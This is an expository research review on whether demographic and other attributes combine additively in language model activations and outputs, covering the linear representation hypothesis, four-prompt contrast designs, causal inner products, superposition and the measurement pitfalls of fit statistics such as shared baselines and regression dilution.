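# Do attributes add up inside language models? Linear composition in activations and in behaviour

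## What it means for attributes to add

Large language models turn text into long lists of numbers, and researchers who study their internals often treat a property of the text, such as its tone or the apparent age of its writer, as a direction in the space of those numbers. Additive, or linear, composition is the further idea that when two properties occur together, the model's internal state changes by the sum of the changes each would cause alone. We can also ask whether effects add in the text a model writes. Two hints about a user may shift an answer by the sum of their separate shifts, or by more or less than that.

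Suppose a user mentions a family Kwanzaa celebration in a chat, and a few turns later writes "no cap", young people's slang for "no lie". The user ends by asking for five films, having never stated a race or an age. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tests five models on dialogues of this kind. Race and age are attributes, which are properties that a prompt states or suggests. The Kwanzaa mention and the slang are cues, which are pieces of text that suggest an attribute without naming it. Suppose the race cue alone moves the model's internal state by one amount and the age cue alone moves it by another. A chat with both cues may or may not move it by the sum of those two amounts.

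### From a prompt to a direction

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer computes its output from a linear projection of the stream and adds that output back to the stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

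That sum is exact by construction, but it is a sum over layers, so it does not imply that attributes add. Each layer's contribution depends on its input through non-linear steps, including the softmax that sets how much each token attends to the others. A layer whose input carries information about both cues can therefore produce an output that neither cue would have produced alone.

An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Yan and colleagues use the last token of the film request, because attention has carried information from every earlier turn to that position. A single activation is hard to interpret, since it reflects the topic, the grammar and the request as well as any cue. Researchers usually address this by running the same conversation with bland filler in place of the cue, then subtracting this neutral activation from the cued one to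 get the contrast. Both prompts end in the same words, so the last token's embedding cancels, and the contrast contains only the difference in what the layers added.

The contrast between two texts is specific to that pair, so researchers average over many pairs to get a vector for the attribute in general, called a concept direction. With matched pairs, the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, hence the common name "difference of means". *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) defines it as the difference between two classes' mean activations at a chosen layer, scaled to length one. The choice of layer matters because Henry reports that the direction separating the two classes keeps rotating over a range of layers before it settles. Scaling matters because it preserves the direction of an attribute's effect but discards its size, and adding two effects requires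 both.

### The four-prompt design

Testing for addition takes four versions of the same prompt: neutral, cue A only, cue B only, and both. Write their activations as h_0, h_A, h_B and h_AB. The single-cue contrasts are v_A = h_A − h_0 and v_B = h_B − h_0, and the mixed-cue contrast is v_AB = h_AB − h_0. The additive prediction for the prompt with both cues is the neutral value plus the two single-cue effects:

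h_0 + v_A + v_B = h_A + h_B − h_0

The interaction is whatever the prediction misses:

h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_0

Regrouping the terms gives (h_AB − h_B) − (h_A − h_0). The first bracket is the effect of cue A when cue B is present, and the second is the effect of cue A alone. Attributes add when the two effects are equal.

The table below uses invented numbers, with activations reduced to two coordinates. The score is the average number of films, out of five, that a rater would link to the cued race or age group.

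| Prompt | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (2, 1) | 0.5 |
| Race cue only | (5, 2) | 1.7 |
| Age cue only | (3, 5) | 1.1 |
| Both cues | (5, 6) | 1.9 |

The race contrast is (3, 1) and the age contrast is (1, 4). Adding both to the neutral activation gives a predicted activation of (6, 6). The observed activation is (5, 6), so the interaction is (−1, 0). In this toy model, the cues add exactly along the second coordinate and fall one unit short along the first.

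The neutral score is 0.5 films. The race cue adds 1.2 and the age cue adds 0.6, so the predicted score with both cues is 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.3 films. The observed score is 1.9, so the interaction is −0.4. The joint effect is sub-additive because it is smaller than the sum of the single effects; if it were larger, it would be super-additive. Adding the two raw scores, 1.7 and 1.1, would give 2.8 because it counts the neutral score twice.

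The terms "sub-additive" and "super-additive" describe single numbers and don't suit vectors well. The two contrasts in the table have lengths of about 3.2 and 4.1, which total 7.3, but their exact vector sum has a length of 6.4 because they point in different directions. So a mixed-cue contrast that is shorter than the two single-cue lengths combined is not evidence against addition.

The design depends on matching the number of cues across dialogues. If the mixed dialogue had two race cues and the race-only dialogue had four, a difference between them could come from the second attribute or from the smaller number of race cues. Yan and colleagues therefore give each single-attribute dialogue as many cues as that attribute has in the mixed one, and fill the remaining turns with neutral text.

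They also compute a statistical interaction, written ψ, which compares four mixed prompts and leaves out the neutral one. For instance, ψ can be the gap between Black-cued and White-cued dialogues under a female cue minus the same gap under a male cue. It shows whether the effect of one attribute depends on the level of the other. ψ can be zero even when the attributes don't add. If all four mixed prompts fell 0.4 films short of their additive predictions, for example, the shortfalls would cancel.

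Addition also bears on how to build a concept direction in the first place. Yan and colleagues describe three recipes for a race direction:

- the race-cued activation minus the neutral one;
- the activation with both cues minus the one with only the other cue;
- the activation of a prompt that states the race outright minus the neutral one.

The first two recipes give the same vector when the interaction is zero, and otherwise they differ by exactly the interaction. In the table they give (3, 1) and (2, 1). The third starts from a different text, so its result need not match theirs even if the attributes add.

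### Three claims under one name

The idea that attributes correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the version closest to this report's question, in which a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

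The best-known early evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that older language models assigned to single words. The vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen". These words fit the four-prompt design. "Man" is the baseline, "woman" changes the gender, "king" adds royalty and "queen" has both changes, so the equation implies that the interaction is close to zero. How often such equations hold depends on the words. Lee and colleagues report that one widely used set of embeddings, GloVe, scored 75% on an earlier analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. A correct answer shows only approximate addition, because the right word only has to be the nearest one to the predicted point.

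Later work uses the name "linear representation hypothesis" for different claims. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that it covers a family of hypotheses. Three of them matter for attributes that occur together.

1. A linear probe can read the attribute off. A probe is a set of weights that multiplies the entries of an activation and adds up the results, and a high total means that the attribute is present.
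2. Adding the attribute's direction to an activation changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.
3. Several attributes combine by addition.

Lee and colleagues separate the first two claims as claims about formation and use. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but only an intervention can show that later computation depends on it. The four-prompt design tests the third claim. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), includes this claim in his definition of a linear representation, which requires that features compose by addition and that a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction. He also observes that the results people cite for the hypothesis mostly come from reading features with probes or from adding vectors, and he takes these results as support for linearity in his sense. They support the addition part less strongly than that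 suggests, as a model with three coordinates shows.

Suppose the neutral activation is (0, 0, 0), the race-cued one is (1, 0, 0), the age-cued one is (0, 1, 0), and the one with both cues is (1, 1, 5). A probe that reads only the first coordinate correctly identifies whether each of the four prompts has the race cue, and a probe on the second does the same for age. But the additive prediction for both cues is (1, 1, 0), and the interaction, (0, 0, 5), accounts for most of the length of the mixed-cue contrast. The third coordinate, which neither probe reads, responds only to the combination. A later layer could use it to favour films about young Black characters, which neither cue would bring up alone.

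The second claim also holds in this model for each attribute on its own. Adding (1, 0, 0) to the neutral activation reproduces the race-cued activation exactly, and adding (0, 1, 0) reproduces the age-cued one. Adding both gives (1, 1, 0), which none of the four prompts produces.

Addition does not guarantee readability either. If both cues moved the activation by (1, 0, 0), the pair would move it by their exact sum, (2, 0, 0), but no probe could tell a race cue from an age cue. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng distinguish these properties mathematically, calling addition linear representation and readability linear accessibility.

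There is a more technical reason not to use a probe in place of a contrast. Yao and colleagues point out that they are different kinds of object, since a contrast is a displacement and a probe is a rule for measuring, although both are lists of numbers of the same length and papers often compare them directly. If we record the first coordinate in units a tenth of the size, every value on it grows tenfold, including the first entry of a contrast. The matching probe weight has to shrink to a tenth to give the same reading.

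Whether a model's attributes add exactly does not depend on the units, because an interaction of zero stays zero in any units, but changing units can change the relative size of a nonzero interaction. In the table above, the interaction is about 17% as long as the mixed-cue contrast before the change of units and about 33% as long after it. Whether attributes count as "largely additive" therefore depends partly on the choice of units.

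### Which vectors add, and where

A claim that attributes add can refer to the contrasts of one particular text or to general concept directions, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the other. Suppose one dialogue suggests the user's race through a holiday, with a contrast of (3, 1), and another suggests it through a dish, with a contrast of (1, 3). The average is (2, 2). Even if each dialogue's mixed-cue contrast exactly equaled the sum of its own single-cue contrasts, the averaged direction would not match the race contrast in either dialogue.

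The opposite error is also possible, because interactions in different dialogues can cancel when averaged. The interaction computed from the averages equals the average of the dialogues' interactions. If one dialogue overshoots its prediction by (1, 0) and another undershoots by the same amount, the averages add exactly although neither dialogue does.

Researchers can add a concept direction to a prompt that nobody has analysed, but they can compute text-specific contrasts only after running the single-cue versions of that text. These contrasts also include everything else the cue evokes. A mention of Kwanzaa, for example, suggests a race, but also December, family and celebration. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate this topical content from a more abstract representation of the user's identity. Sums of text-specific contrasts could therefore match well even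 in a model that has no general race direction.

Attributes can likewise add in activations without adding in behaviour, or the reverse, because a readout lies between the measured activation and the finished answer. The readout consists of the remaining layers, the softmax that turns scores into probabilities, and the decoding rule that picks the words. The activations in the table had an interaction of (−1, 0). If the readout depends only on the second coordinate, its values are 1, 2, 5 and 6, so the attributes add exactly in behaviour despite interacting in the activations. If the second coordinate sets the number of age-related films on a list with five places, the counts are 1, 2, 5 and 5, so the output falls one film short of the sum even though the coordinate adds exactly.

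Internal and behavioural tests also use different units. An internal test compares the length of a leftover vector with the length of a contrast, while a behavioural test counts films or measures how far apart two lists of recommendations are. Yan and colleagues caution that their internal and external measures are not directly comparable, so a 30% remainder in the activations would not be equivalent to a 30% shortfall in the output.

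## Theory: when attribute directions should add and when they cannot

At the last step of a transformer, addition in activations and addition in output imply each other. A normalisation step rescales the final residual stream into a vector z. The model holds one output vector, called an unembedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Write u_y for the unembedding of token y. The dot product z · u_y is that token's score, so the softmax gives

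P(y) ∝ exp(z · u_y)

The log-odds of token y over token y′ are the logarithm of P(y) divided by P(y′). The division cancels the softmax's overall scaling and leaves a linear function of z:

log [P(y) / P(y′)] = z · (u_y − u_y′)

Now suppose the final activations add, so that z_AB = z_A + z_B − z_0. For every pair of tokens, the log-odds with both cues then equal the log-odds with cue A, plus those with cue B, minus the neutral ones. Removing the logarithms gives

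P(y | A, B) ∝ P(y | A) P(y | B) / P(y | neutral)

Each cue multiplies the odds of one token over another, so if the race cue doubles those odds and the age cue triples them, the two cues together make them six times as high.

Bayes' rule gives the same formula for an ideal predictor when the cues are independent evidence about the next token. Cues are independent in this sense if, among texts that continue with a given token, one cue is equally common whether or not the other is present. So attributes should add when their cues contribute separate evidence, but not when one cue largely repeats the other. For example, after a mention of Kwanzaa, a mention of the kinara (the candle holder used in the celebration) adds little information about the user's background.

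Conversely, suppose the log-odds add for every pair of tokens, and write i for the interaction z_AB − z_A − z_B + z_0. Then i · (u_y − u_y′) = 0 for every pair, so i is perpendicular to every difference between unembeddings. If those differences span the whole space, i must be zero. If they don't, i can be nonzero, but only in directions that have no effect on the next token. Vocabularies usually have many more tokens than z has dimensions, so the differences are likely, but not guaranteed, to span the space.

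Addition at this point is therefore a property of the model's output probabilities. If two models have identical probabilities, and the unembedding differences span the space in each, then addition holds in both or in neither. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language-model theory (2026), reports a broader "all-or-none" theorem for linear properties, which holds under specific conditions.

First, the result applies only to z. The residual stream just before normalisation can add exactly even when z does not, because the four prompts' streams can differ in length and so be rescaled by different factors. Second, the result applies to one token at a time. A film title usually takes several tokens, and the constant omitted by the "∝" sign changes with the words already written, so the product formula doesn't carry over exactly to whole titles.

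### Causal separability

The derivation does not establish whether an attribute has a direction of its own. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formally describe when it does in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept as something about the output that can change on its own, such as the gender that separates "king" from "queen". They consider only concepts with two values and assume that the output word reveals the value. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language (English or French) are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change from English to both languages at once.

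A concept can have one direction among the unembeddings and another among the final activations. Gender has an unembedding direction if u_queen − u_king is parallel to u_woman − u_man and to every other such difference. Its activation direction comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", that change the probability of the target concept without affecting any causally separable concept. Park and colleagues prove that adding the activation direction for gender raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves the log-odds of "roi" over "king" constant. Because log-odds are linear in the final activation, adding a gender direction and a language direction together changes them by the sum of the two separate effects.

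These definitions fix a direction but not its length, so the contrasts between real prompts may not add. Suppose the neutral activation is (0, 0), the race-cued one (3, 0), the age-cued one (0, 4), and the one with both cues (1, 4). The race cue shifts the activation along the first coordinate with or without the age cue, but the shift shrinks from 3 to 1 when the age cue is present, so the interaction is (−2, 0).

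This can happen only because the age effect changes direction, from (0, 4) to (−2, 4). If both effects kept their directions, and the directions differed, the four activations would form a shape with parallel opposite sides, which is a parallelogram. Its opposite sides would also have equal lengths, so the interaction would be zero. So if both attributes are represented perfectly linearly, their effects must add exactly. This condition is hard to meet because each cue would have to change one concept without changing any separable concept.

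User attributes also fit the formalism poorly. A user's age is not a property of the next word, and few word pairs differ only in the age of the person who asked. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) raises the same problem for truthfulness, which does not correspond to specific token pairs. Even a concept with a clear meaning, such as whether a word names an animal, may have no natural opposite. Park and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the formalism to such concepts and represent them as vectors with a length as well as a direction.

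### The causal inner product and its critics

Claims about attribute directions often rely on the angles between them, but Park and colleagues point out that training does not determine these angles. If we multiply every unembedding by an invertible matrix and every final activation by the transpose of that matrix's inverse, the dot products between activations and unembeddings stay the same, and so do the model's probabilities, but the angles between concept directions can change.

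They therefore use a causal inner product, which defines angles so that the unembedding directions of any two causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Under certain conditions, it also converts a concept's unembedding direction into its activation direction, so one can compute a steering vector from a list of word pairs.

To compute it, they assume that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly drawn token is French, for example, should reveal little about its gender. The assumption narrows the options but leaves one free number per dimension. They settle on a simple member of the family, in which the inner product of vectors a and b is

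aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. Using it amounts to whitening, which means rescaling the space so that the unembeddings vary equally in all directions.

They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. For every concept except "thing to part", differences between paired words lined up with the concept's direction far better than differences between random words did. Most pairs of concept directions were close to perpendicular. The exceptions were mostly between related concepts, such as verb forms and languages. In one test, as they added more of the gender direction to the activation for "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

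The intervention is better evidence for the theory than the right angles are. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that the geometry found for categorical and hierarchical concepts appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Lee and colleagues explain that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that whitening can produce this result even without causal separability. A clear departure from a right angle may be more informative. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the same inner product and treats such departures as signs of association between concepts.

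Attributes can add whatever the angle between their directions, so none of this settles whether they do. Perpendicular directions let us change one attribute without disturbing another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) accordingly describes causal separability as motivating an ideal case in which steering has no side effects.

Yao and colleagues use the mathematics of group actions to sort such claims by which changes of coordinates leave them true. Exact addition holds after any invertible linear change of coordinates, even combined with a shift. Only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling preserve angles. A finding that attributes are perpendicular therefore depends on the chosen geometry as well as the model.

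It also matters where in the model we measure the remainder. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys. A model's weights can change so that one set stretches while the other shrinks to compensate, which changes the angles and relative lengths among the keys but not the model's output. Yao and colleagues conclude that such quantities do not describe the function the model computes. This particular change does not affect the residual stream, so the stream is a safer place to measure a remainder.

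One objection is that training produces a single set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model people use. Yao and colleagues agree but reply that anyone who generalises from that geometry must show that it is stable across training runs.

### Why training might produce linear structure

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) ask why next-token training would line up concept directions in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They study a simplified language in which each token corresponds to a unique list of yes-or-no concepts. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The probabilities of the open concepts depend on the context only through the fixed ones. The model learns one vector per context and one per token, and the softmax of their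 dot products gives the next-token probabilities.

Their simpler argument assumes that in every context that leaves gender open, the model learns the same log-odds of male over female, whatever the other concepts are. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent in the training data. Each such context vector then has the same dot product with u_king − u_queen as with u_man − u_woman, so the two differences are equal within the space that these context vectors span. Jiang and colleagues state only that the directions are parallel, but this equality also means that gender and royalty add within that space. They acknowledge that matching log-odds in every context is a stringent requirement for real language.

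Their other argument drops that requirement and relies on how gradient descent, the usual training procedure, behaves. A context that fixes gender as female should give "king" a probability of zero. The softmax can only approach zero as the score gap between "queen" and "king" grows, so these contexts increasingly determine the direction of u_queen − u_king. On a simplified loss function, gradient descent turns every such difference towards the single direction that best separates female contexts from male ones, so all the gender differences become parallel in the limit.

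The proof covers a small part of the training problem. It uses two contexts, one that fixes the concept as on and another that fixes it as off, and holds their vectors constant. A further theorem covers the case where context and token vectors are trained together, provided they start out perpendicular and equal in length. Both results concern angles, so they don't establish that a concept has the same size of effect in every context.

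The variety of contexts also matters. Jiang and colleagues give a three-concept example in which a model learns only from contexts about the first two. Switching the second concept then moves the token vector in a different direction depending on whether the first concept is on or off. Removing this interaction takes a wider range of contexts, though their simulations suggest that a complete set is not always necessary.

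In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was between 0.97 and 0.997, where 1 means parallel. Even a cosine of 0.97 allows a sizeable interaction, because two vectors of equal length with that cosine differ by about a quarter of their length. In LLaMA-2, context and token directions for the same concept aligned less closely than in the simulations, but better than those for unrelated concepts.

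More recent work disputes that training has to end in parallel directions. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solve the training of a small linear network exactly. Its inputs have two attributes, shape and colour. They measure the cosine between the shape contrast for red objects and the shape contrast for blue ones. In their symmetric setting this equals

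(1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

where ν is the squared length of the interaction component divided by that of the shape component. The interaction component separates red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares. With no interaction the cosine is 1.

The cosine at the end of training follows the same formula, with ν replaced by the square root of ν_x ν_y, where ν_x and ν_y are the ratios in the inputs and the targets. If the interaction component is half as long as the shape component in both the inputs and the targets, each ratio is 0.25 and the final cosine is 0.6. The contrasts are parallel only if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction. Hand-made labels for shape and colour usually meet that condition. Yang and colleagues note that next-token prediction may not, because its targets are words sampled from a distribution.

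Alignment can also depend on when training stops. If a network starts with very small weights, the cosine can come close to 1 and stay there for a long time before falling. In deeper linear networks, later layers are better aligned than earlier ones if the targets are better aligned than the inputs.

Non-linear steps tend to weaken the alignment. Yang and colleagues proved this for two kinds of non-linearity in infinitely wide two-layer networks. They then tested it in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, on 18 translation concepts with 80 word pairs each. When they removed the non-linearity from the feed-forward block just before the final residual stream, alignment rose for all 18 concepts. Probes generalised as well or better for 17 of them, and accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average. The change is small, but it shows that some of the interaction comes from this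 part of the network.

### Why the last-layer result does not reach the middle

Lee and colleagues stress that the guarantees of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues apply only to the last layer, though researchers often cite them for middle layers. If h is an activation in a middle layer and F(h) is what the remaining layers turn it into, the log-odds are F(h) · (u_y − u_y′). Because F is non-linear, addition in h neither guarantees addition in the log-odds nor follows from it. F also depends on activations other than h, since later layers can still attend to the earlier tokens where the cues appeared.

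The result may hold approximately for weak cues if F is smooth at the scale of the contrasts. A smooth function is close to linear over short distances, and the largest error in the sum is proportional to the product of the two contrasts' sizes. Halving both contrasts halves the predicted change but quarters that error, so weak cues should come closer to adding than strong ones.

### What a plain sum cannot express

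A prompt about a young doctor and an old patient contains the same four attributes as one about an old doctor and a young patient. If each attribute contributes a fixed vector, the two sums are identical. The binding problem is that nothing in the activation then indicates who is young.

A model can avoid mixing up two people's attributes by using a separate vector for each pairing of role and attribute, such as "the doctor is young" and "the patient is young". These vectors can still add, but the model needs many more of them. It can also keep each person's attributes at different token positions until a later layer uses them. Two cues about the same user don't cause this problem, because both attributes belong to one person. The problem returns when a young user asks for films to watch with a grandparent.

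Addition also fails for exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose a model has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether exactly one of the doctor and the patient is young. The log-odds of "yes" should be positive when only the doctor or only the patient is young, and negative when neither is. Under addition, the log-odds when both are young equal the sum of the two positive values minus the negative one. That total is positive, so the model wrongly answers "yes". A model that answers all four versions correctly must therefore have a nonzero interaction in its final activation.

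An earlier layer can still hold a plain sum, because the non-linear layers after it can compute exclusive-or from that sum, which a linear readout cannot do. Let a be 1 if the doctor is young and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for the patient. A neuron that computes max(0, a + b − 1) is active only when both are young, and subtracting twice its output from a + b gives exclusive-or.

Interference comes from a shortage of dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Suppose the race direction is (1, 0) and the age direction is (0.6, 0.8). A race cue of strength 5 produces the activation (5, 0), whose projection onto the age direction is 3 even though the prompt has no age cue.

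The two attributes still add despite the overlap, but the overlap becomes an interaction when a later neuron applies a threshold. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which the age projection exceeds 4, and zero otherwise. The race cue alone gives a projection of 3, as does an age cue of strength 3, so neither activates the neuron on its own. Together they give 6, and the neuron outputs 2. With only two attributes, a better-chosen readout could cancel the overlap, but no set of linear readouts can do so for every attribute once the directions outnumber the dimensions.

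In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) treats an object as having an attribute if its projection onto the attribute's direction exceeds a threshold. Each attribute therefore defines a half-space, and a concept with several attributes is the region where their half-spaces overlap. To combine two concepts, Xiong scores each one on every attribute and keeps the smaller score. For example, scores of (2, 1) and (1, 3) combine to (1, 1), whereas adding them gives (3, 4).

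The two accounts describe different operations, since adding directions moves an activation and intersecting regions classifies it. Xiong proves that thresholded directions produce a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a most general common subconcept and a most specific common superconcept. Any yes-or-no table of objects and attributes has that structure, so the theorem alone is weak evidence about language models. Xiong also reports support from tests on WordNet, a database of word meanings, using attribute labels that GPT-4o generated. A simpler version of the account works only if a single shift of the space can set all the thresholds to zero. Such a shift always exists when the attribute directions are linearly independent, but they cannot all be independent under superposition.

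### Combinations absent from training

A model may be given two cues together that appeared only separately in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, prove what one class of models can do in that case. These kernel models have a fixed internal representation, which may be non-linear, and only a linear readout of it is trained. Each input component, such as an object's shape or its colour, starts in a separate set of perpendicular directions.

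They show that the output of such a model is always a sum of values for the combinations that it saw in training, a property that they call conjunction-wise additivity. With two components, the output for a pair from the training data is

f₁(first) + f₂(second) + f₁₂(the pair)

The last term can take any value, so the model can fit any training data, including exclusive-or. For a new pair, that term is missing, so the output is the sum of the first two terms. If such a model learns that A matches B and B matches C, it cannot infer that A matches C.

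With three components, a model can respond correctly to new combinations in some tasks that are not a sum of three separate effects. Suppose the type of request determines which cue matters, so that age matters for music and heritage matters for holiday recipes. A model that has seen every request with every cue has a value for each of those pairs, so it can respond correctly to a new pairing of age and heritage.

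A model that can express the right rule may not learn it. Lippl and Stachenfeld find that these models store part of what they learn in the pair term even when the task is exactly additive. That part is missing for a new pair, so the answer can be wrong. They call this error a memorisation leak. A model can also learn a more prominent combination that only partly predicts the training answers, and then memorise the exceptions.

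The theory also captured the behaviour of several image-recognition networks on conjunction-wise additive tasks. It is less certain to apply to language models, because networks that change their internal representations during training are not always bound by this limit. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that such networks can generalise on the matching task, where kernel models fail. If language models behave partly like kernel models, rare pairs of cues should combine more additively than common ones, because the model will have learned a pair term for the common pairs during training.

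## Measurement: testing whether a mixed contrast is the sum of its parts

Attributes rarely add exactly in a real model, so a test has to measure how close they come. Some common tests give high scores to activations that do not add.

### From a strict test to a lenient one

The strictest test divides the length of the interaction by the length of the mixed-cue contrast:

‖v_AB − v_A − v_B‖ / ‖v_AB‖

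The ratio is zero only if the attributes add exactly. It is 0.17 in the toy model of a race cue and an age cue, where v_A is (3, 1), v_B is (1, 4) and v_AB is (3, 5). The test has no adjustable parameters, so the single-cue prompts fully determine the prediction.

The cosine between v_AB and v_A + v_B is a weaker test because it compares directions but not lengths. If each cue lost half its effect when the other was present, v_AB would be half the predicted sum and the cosine would still be 1. In the toy model, the cosine is 0.99.

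Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, uses both measures on prompts that combine a persona and a task, such as "As Warren Buffett, give advice". Xu also reports the cosine between the two single contrasts. If v_A and v_B pointed the same way, a mixed contrast equal to either of them would line up perfectly with their sum, and the test would be trivial to pass. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the single contrasts were typically far from parallel, with a median cosine of 0.17 across 48 persona-task combinations at a middle layer and the last prompt token. The median cosine between the mixed contrast and the sum was 0.82.

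The cosine of 0.82 between the mixed contrast v_AB and the sum of the single contrasts is weaker evidence of addition than it looks. Suppose the single contrasts have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.17 with each other, and the model ignores one attribute when both are present. The mixed contrast then equals one of the single contrasts, but its cosine with the sum is still about 0.77. A cosine with the sum is therefore hard to interpret without the cosines between v_AB and each single contrast.

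A more lenient test still lets the two contrasts have any weights:

v_AB ≈ αv_A + βv_B

Least squares picks the weights that leave the shortest remainder, by solving two equations:

α(v_A · v_A) + β(v_A · v_B) = v_A · v_AB

α(v_A · v_B) + β(v_B · v_B) = v_B · v_AB

The reconstruction fit is then

ρ = 1 − ‖v_AB − αv_A − βv_B‖ / ‖v_AB‖

Yan and colleagues use this test for demographic cues and fit the weights separately for each dialogue and layer.

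The weighted sums of v_A and v_B form a plane, and ρ measures how close v_AB lies to it. Addition also requires both weights to be 1. In the toy model, ρ is 1 because the model has only two coordinates, so every vector lies in the plane. The attributes still do not add, because the weights are 0.64 and 1.09. A mixed contrast equal to v_A − v_B would also give a ρ of 1, even though the age cue would be working in reverse.

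In a real model, a vector is much less likely to lie near the plane by accident. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, has on average only about 0.05% of its squared length in any given plane. A high ρ is therefore good evidence that v_AB has much in common with the single-cue contrasts, but we need the weights to tell whether the contrasts add. We need these weights for each dialogue, because weights of (1.4, 0.6) in one dialogue and (0.6, 1.4) in another average to (1, 1), the weights of an exact sum.

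The strict and lenient tests are related. The least-squares remainder is perpendicular to the plane, so

‖interaction‖² = ‖remainder‖² + ‖(α − 1)v_A + (β − 1)v_B‖²

The remainder is the part of the mixed contrast that no weighting of the single contrasts can produce. The other term on the right-hand side comes from weights that differ from 1. The interaction is therefore never shorter than the remainder, so a ρ of 0.65 means that the interaction is at least 35% as long as the mixed contrast.

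### Converting ρ to a share of squared length

Most regression studies report how much of the squared length or variance a model explains, and ρ uses plain length instead. Because the remainder is perpendicular to the fitted vector, Pythagoras's theorem converts one into the other:

share of squared length explained = 1 − (1 − ρ)²

Yan and colleagues report a mean ρ of about 0.65, which converts to 1 − 0.35², or about 88% of the squared length. The unexplained share is therefore 35% or 12%, depending on the measure. The two measures also differ widely at lower values, where a ρ of 0.1 corresponds to 19% of the squared length and a ρ of 0.5 to 75%.

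Converting an average ρ slightly overstates the average share, because the formula is curved. The error equals the variance of ρ across samples, so a standard deviation of 0.1 would make the estimate one percentage point too high.

### What the shared neutral prompt contributes

All three contrasts subtract the same neutral activation, h_0, so anything peculiar to that prompt affects all of them. This shared effect alone can produce a fit, as a hypothetical example shows.

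Suppose that the cues have no consistent effect at all. The four activations are unrelated vectors that vary equally around a common mean, each with an expected squared distance of s from it. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so only the shared h_0 contributes to the dot product of two contrasts, and that product is about s. Each contrast has a squared length of about 2s, half from its own activation and half from h_0. After dividing by s, the least-squares equations become

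2α + β = 1

α + 2β = 1

Both weights are 1/3. The plane contains a third of the squared length of v_AB, so ρ is 1 − √(2/3), or about 0.18. The cosine between v_AB and v_A + v_B is 0.58. The strict ratio is 1.41, so the interaction is longer than the mixed contrast.

Biologists face the same problem. *When normalization induces correlation* simulates three independent variables in 1,000 individuals and subtracts one from the other two. The correlation between those two rises from about 0 to about 0.5, which is the cosine between v_A and v_B in the invented case. *Impact of measurement noise, experimental design, and estimation methods* studies how to reconstruct biological networks from the effects of perturbing them. In its simulations, sharing one control measurement across several perturbations makes the estimated effects positively correlated, and using a separate control for each removes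 the correlation.

Researchers could do the same with language models by writing several neutral versions of each dialogue, each with different filler, and subtracting a different version for each contrast. The expected fit for unrelated activations would then be close to zero.

The shared neutral prompt is not enough to explain a high fit with high weights. To reach a ρ of 0.65 with otherwise unrelated activations, h_0 would have to vary about eleven times as much as the others in squared length, and the weights would still be below 1/2. A large common difference between the neutral prompt and all the cued ones has a similar effect. Bland filler might cause such a difference, for example, if any personal detail moved the activation in the same direction.

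### Why weights below one do not prove compression

Weights of 0.8 or 0.9 can appear even when the effects add exactly, so they don't prove that each cue loses some of its effect when another is present.

In another invented case, the race and age signals are perpendicular, each has a squared length of 1, and they add exactly. Each of the four activations also contains noise with a squared length of 0.1, unrelated to the noise in the others. "Noise" here means the effects of particular wording, such as the filler that replaces a missing cue. It isn't randomness, since the model computes the same activations every time it processes the same prompt.

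The squared length of v_A is 1.2, which is 1 from the signal and 0.1 from each of the two noise terms. The dot product of v_A and v_B is 0.1, from the shared neutral prompt. The dot product of v_A and v_AB is 1.1. By symmetry the weights are equal, so

1.2α + 0.1α = 1.1

and both are about 0.85. The share of squared length explained is also 85%, and ρ is about 0.61. The weights fall below 1 because the single-cue contrasts are noisy copies of the signals, and least squares gives a noisy predictor less weight. Statisticians call this regression dilution.

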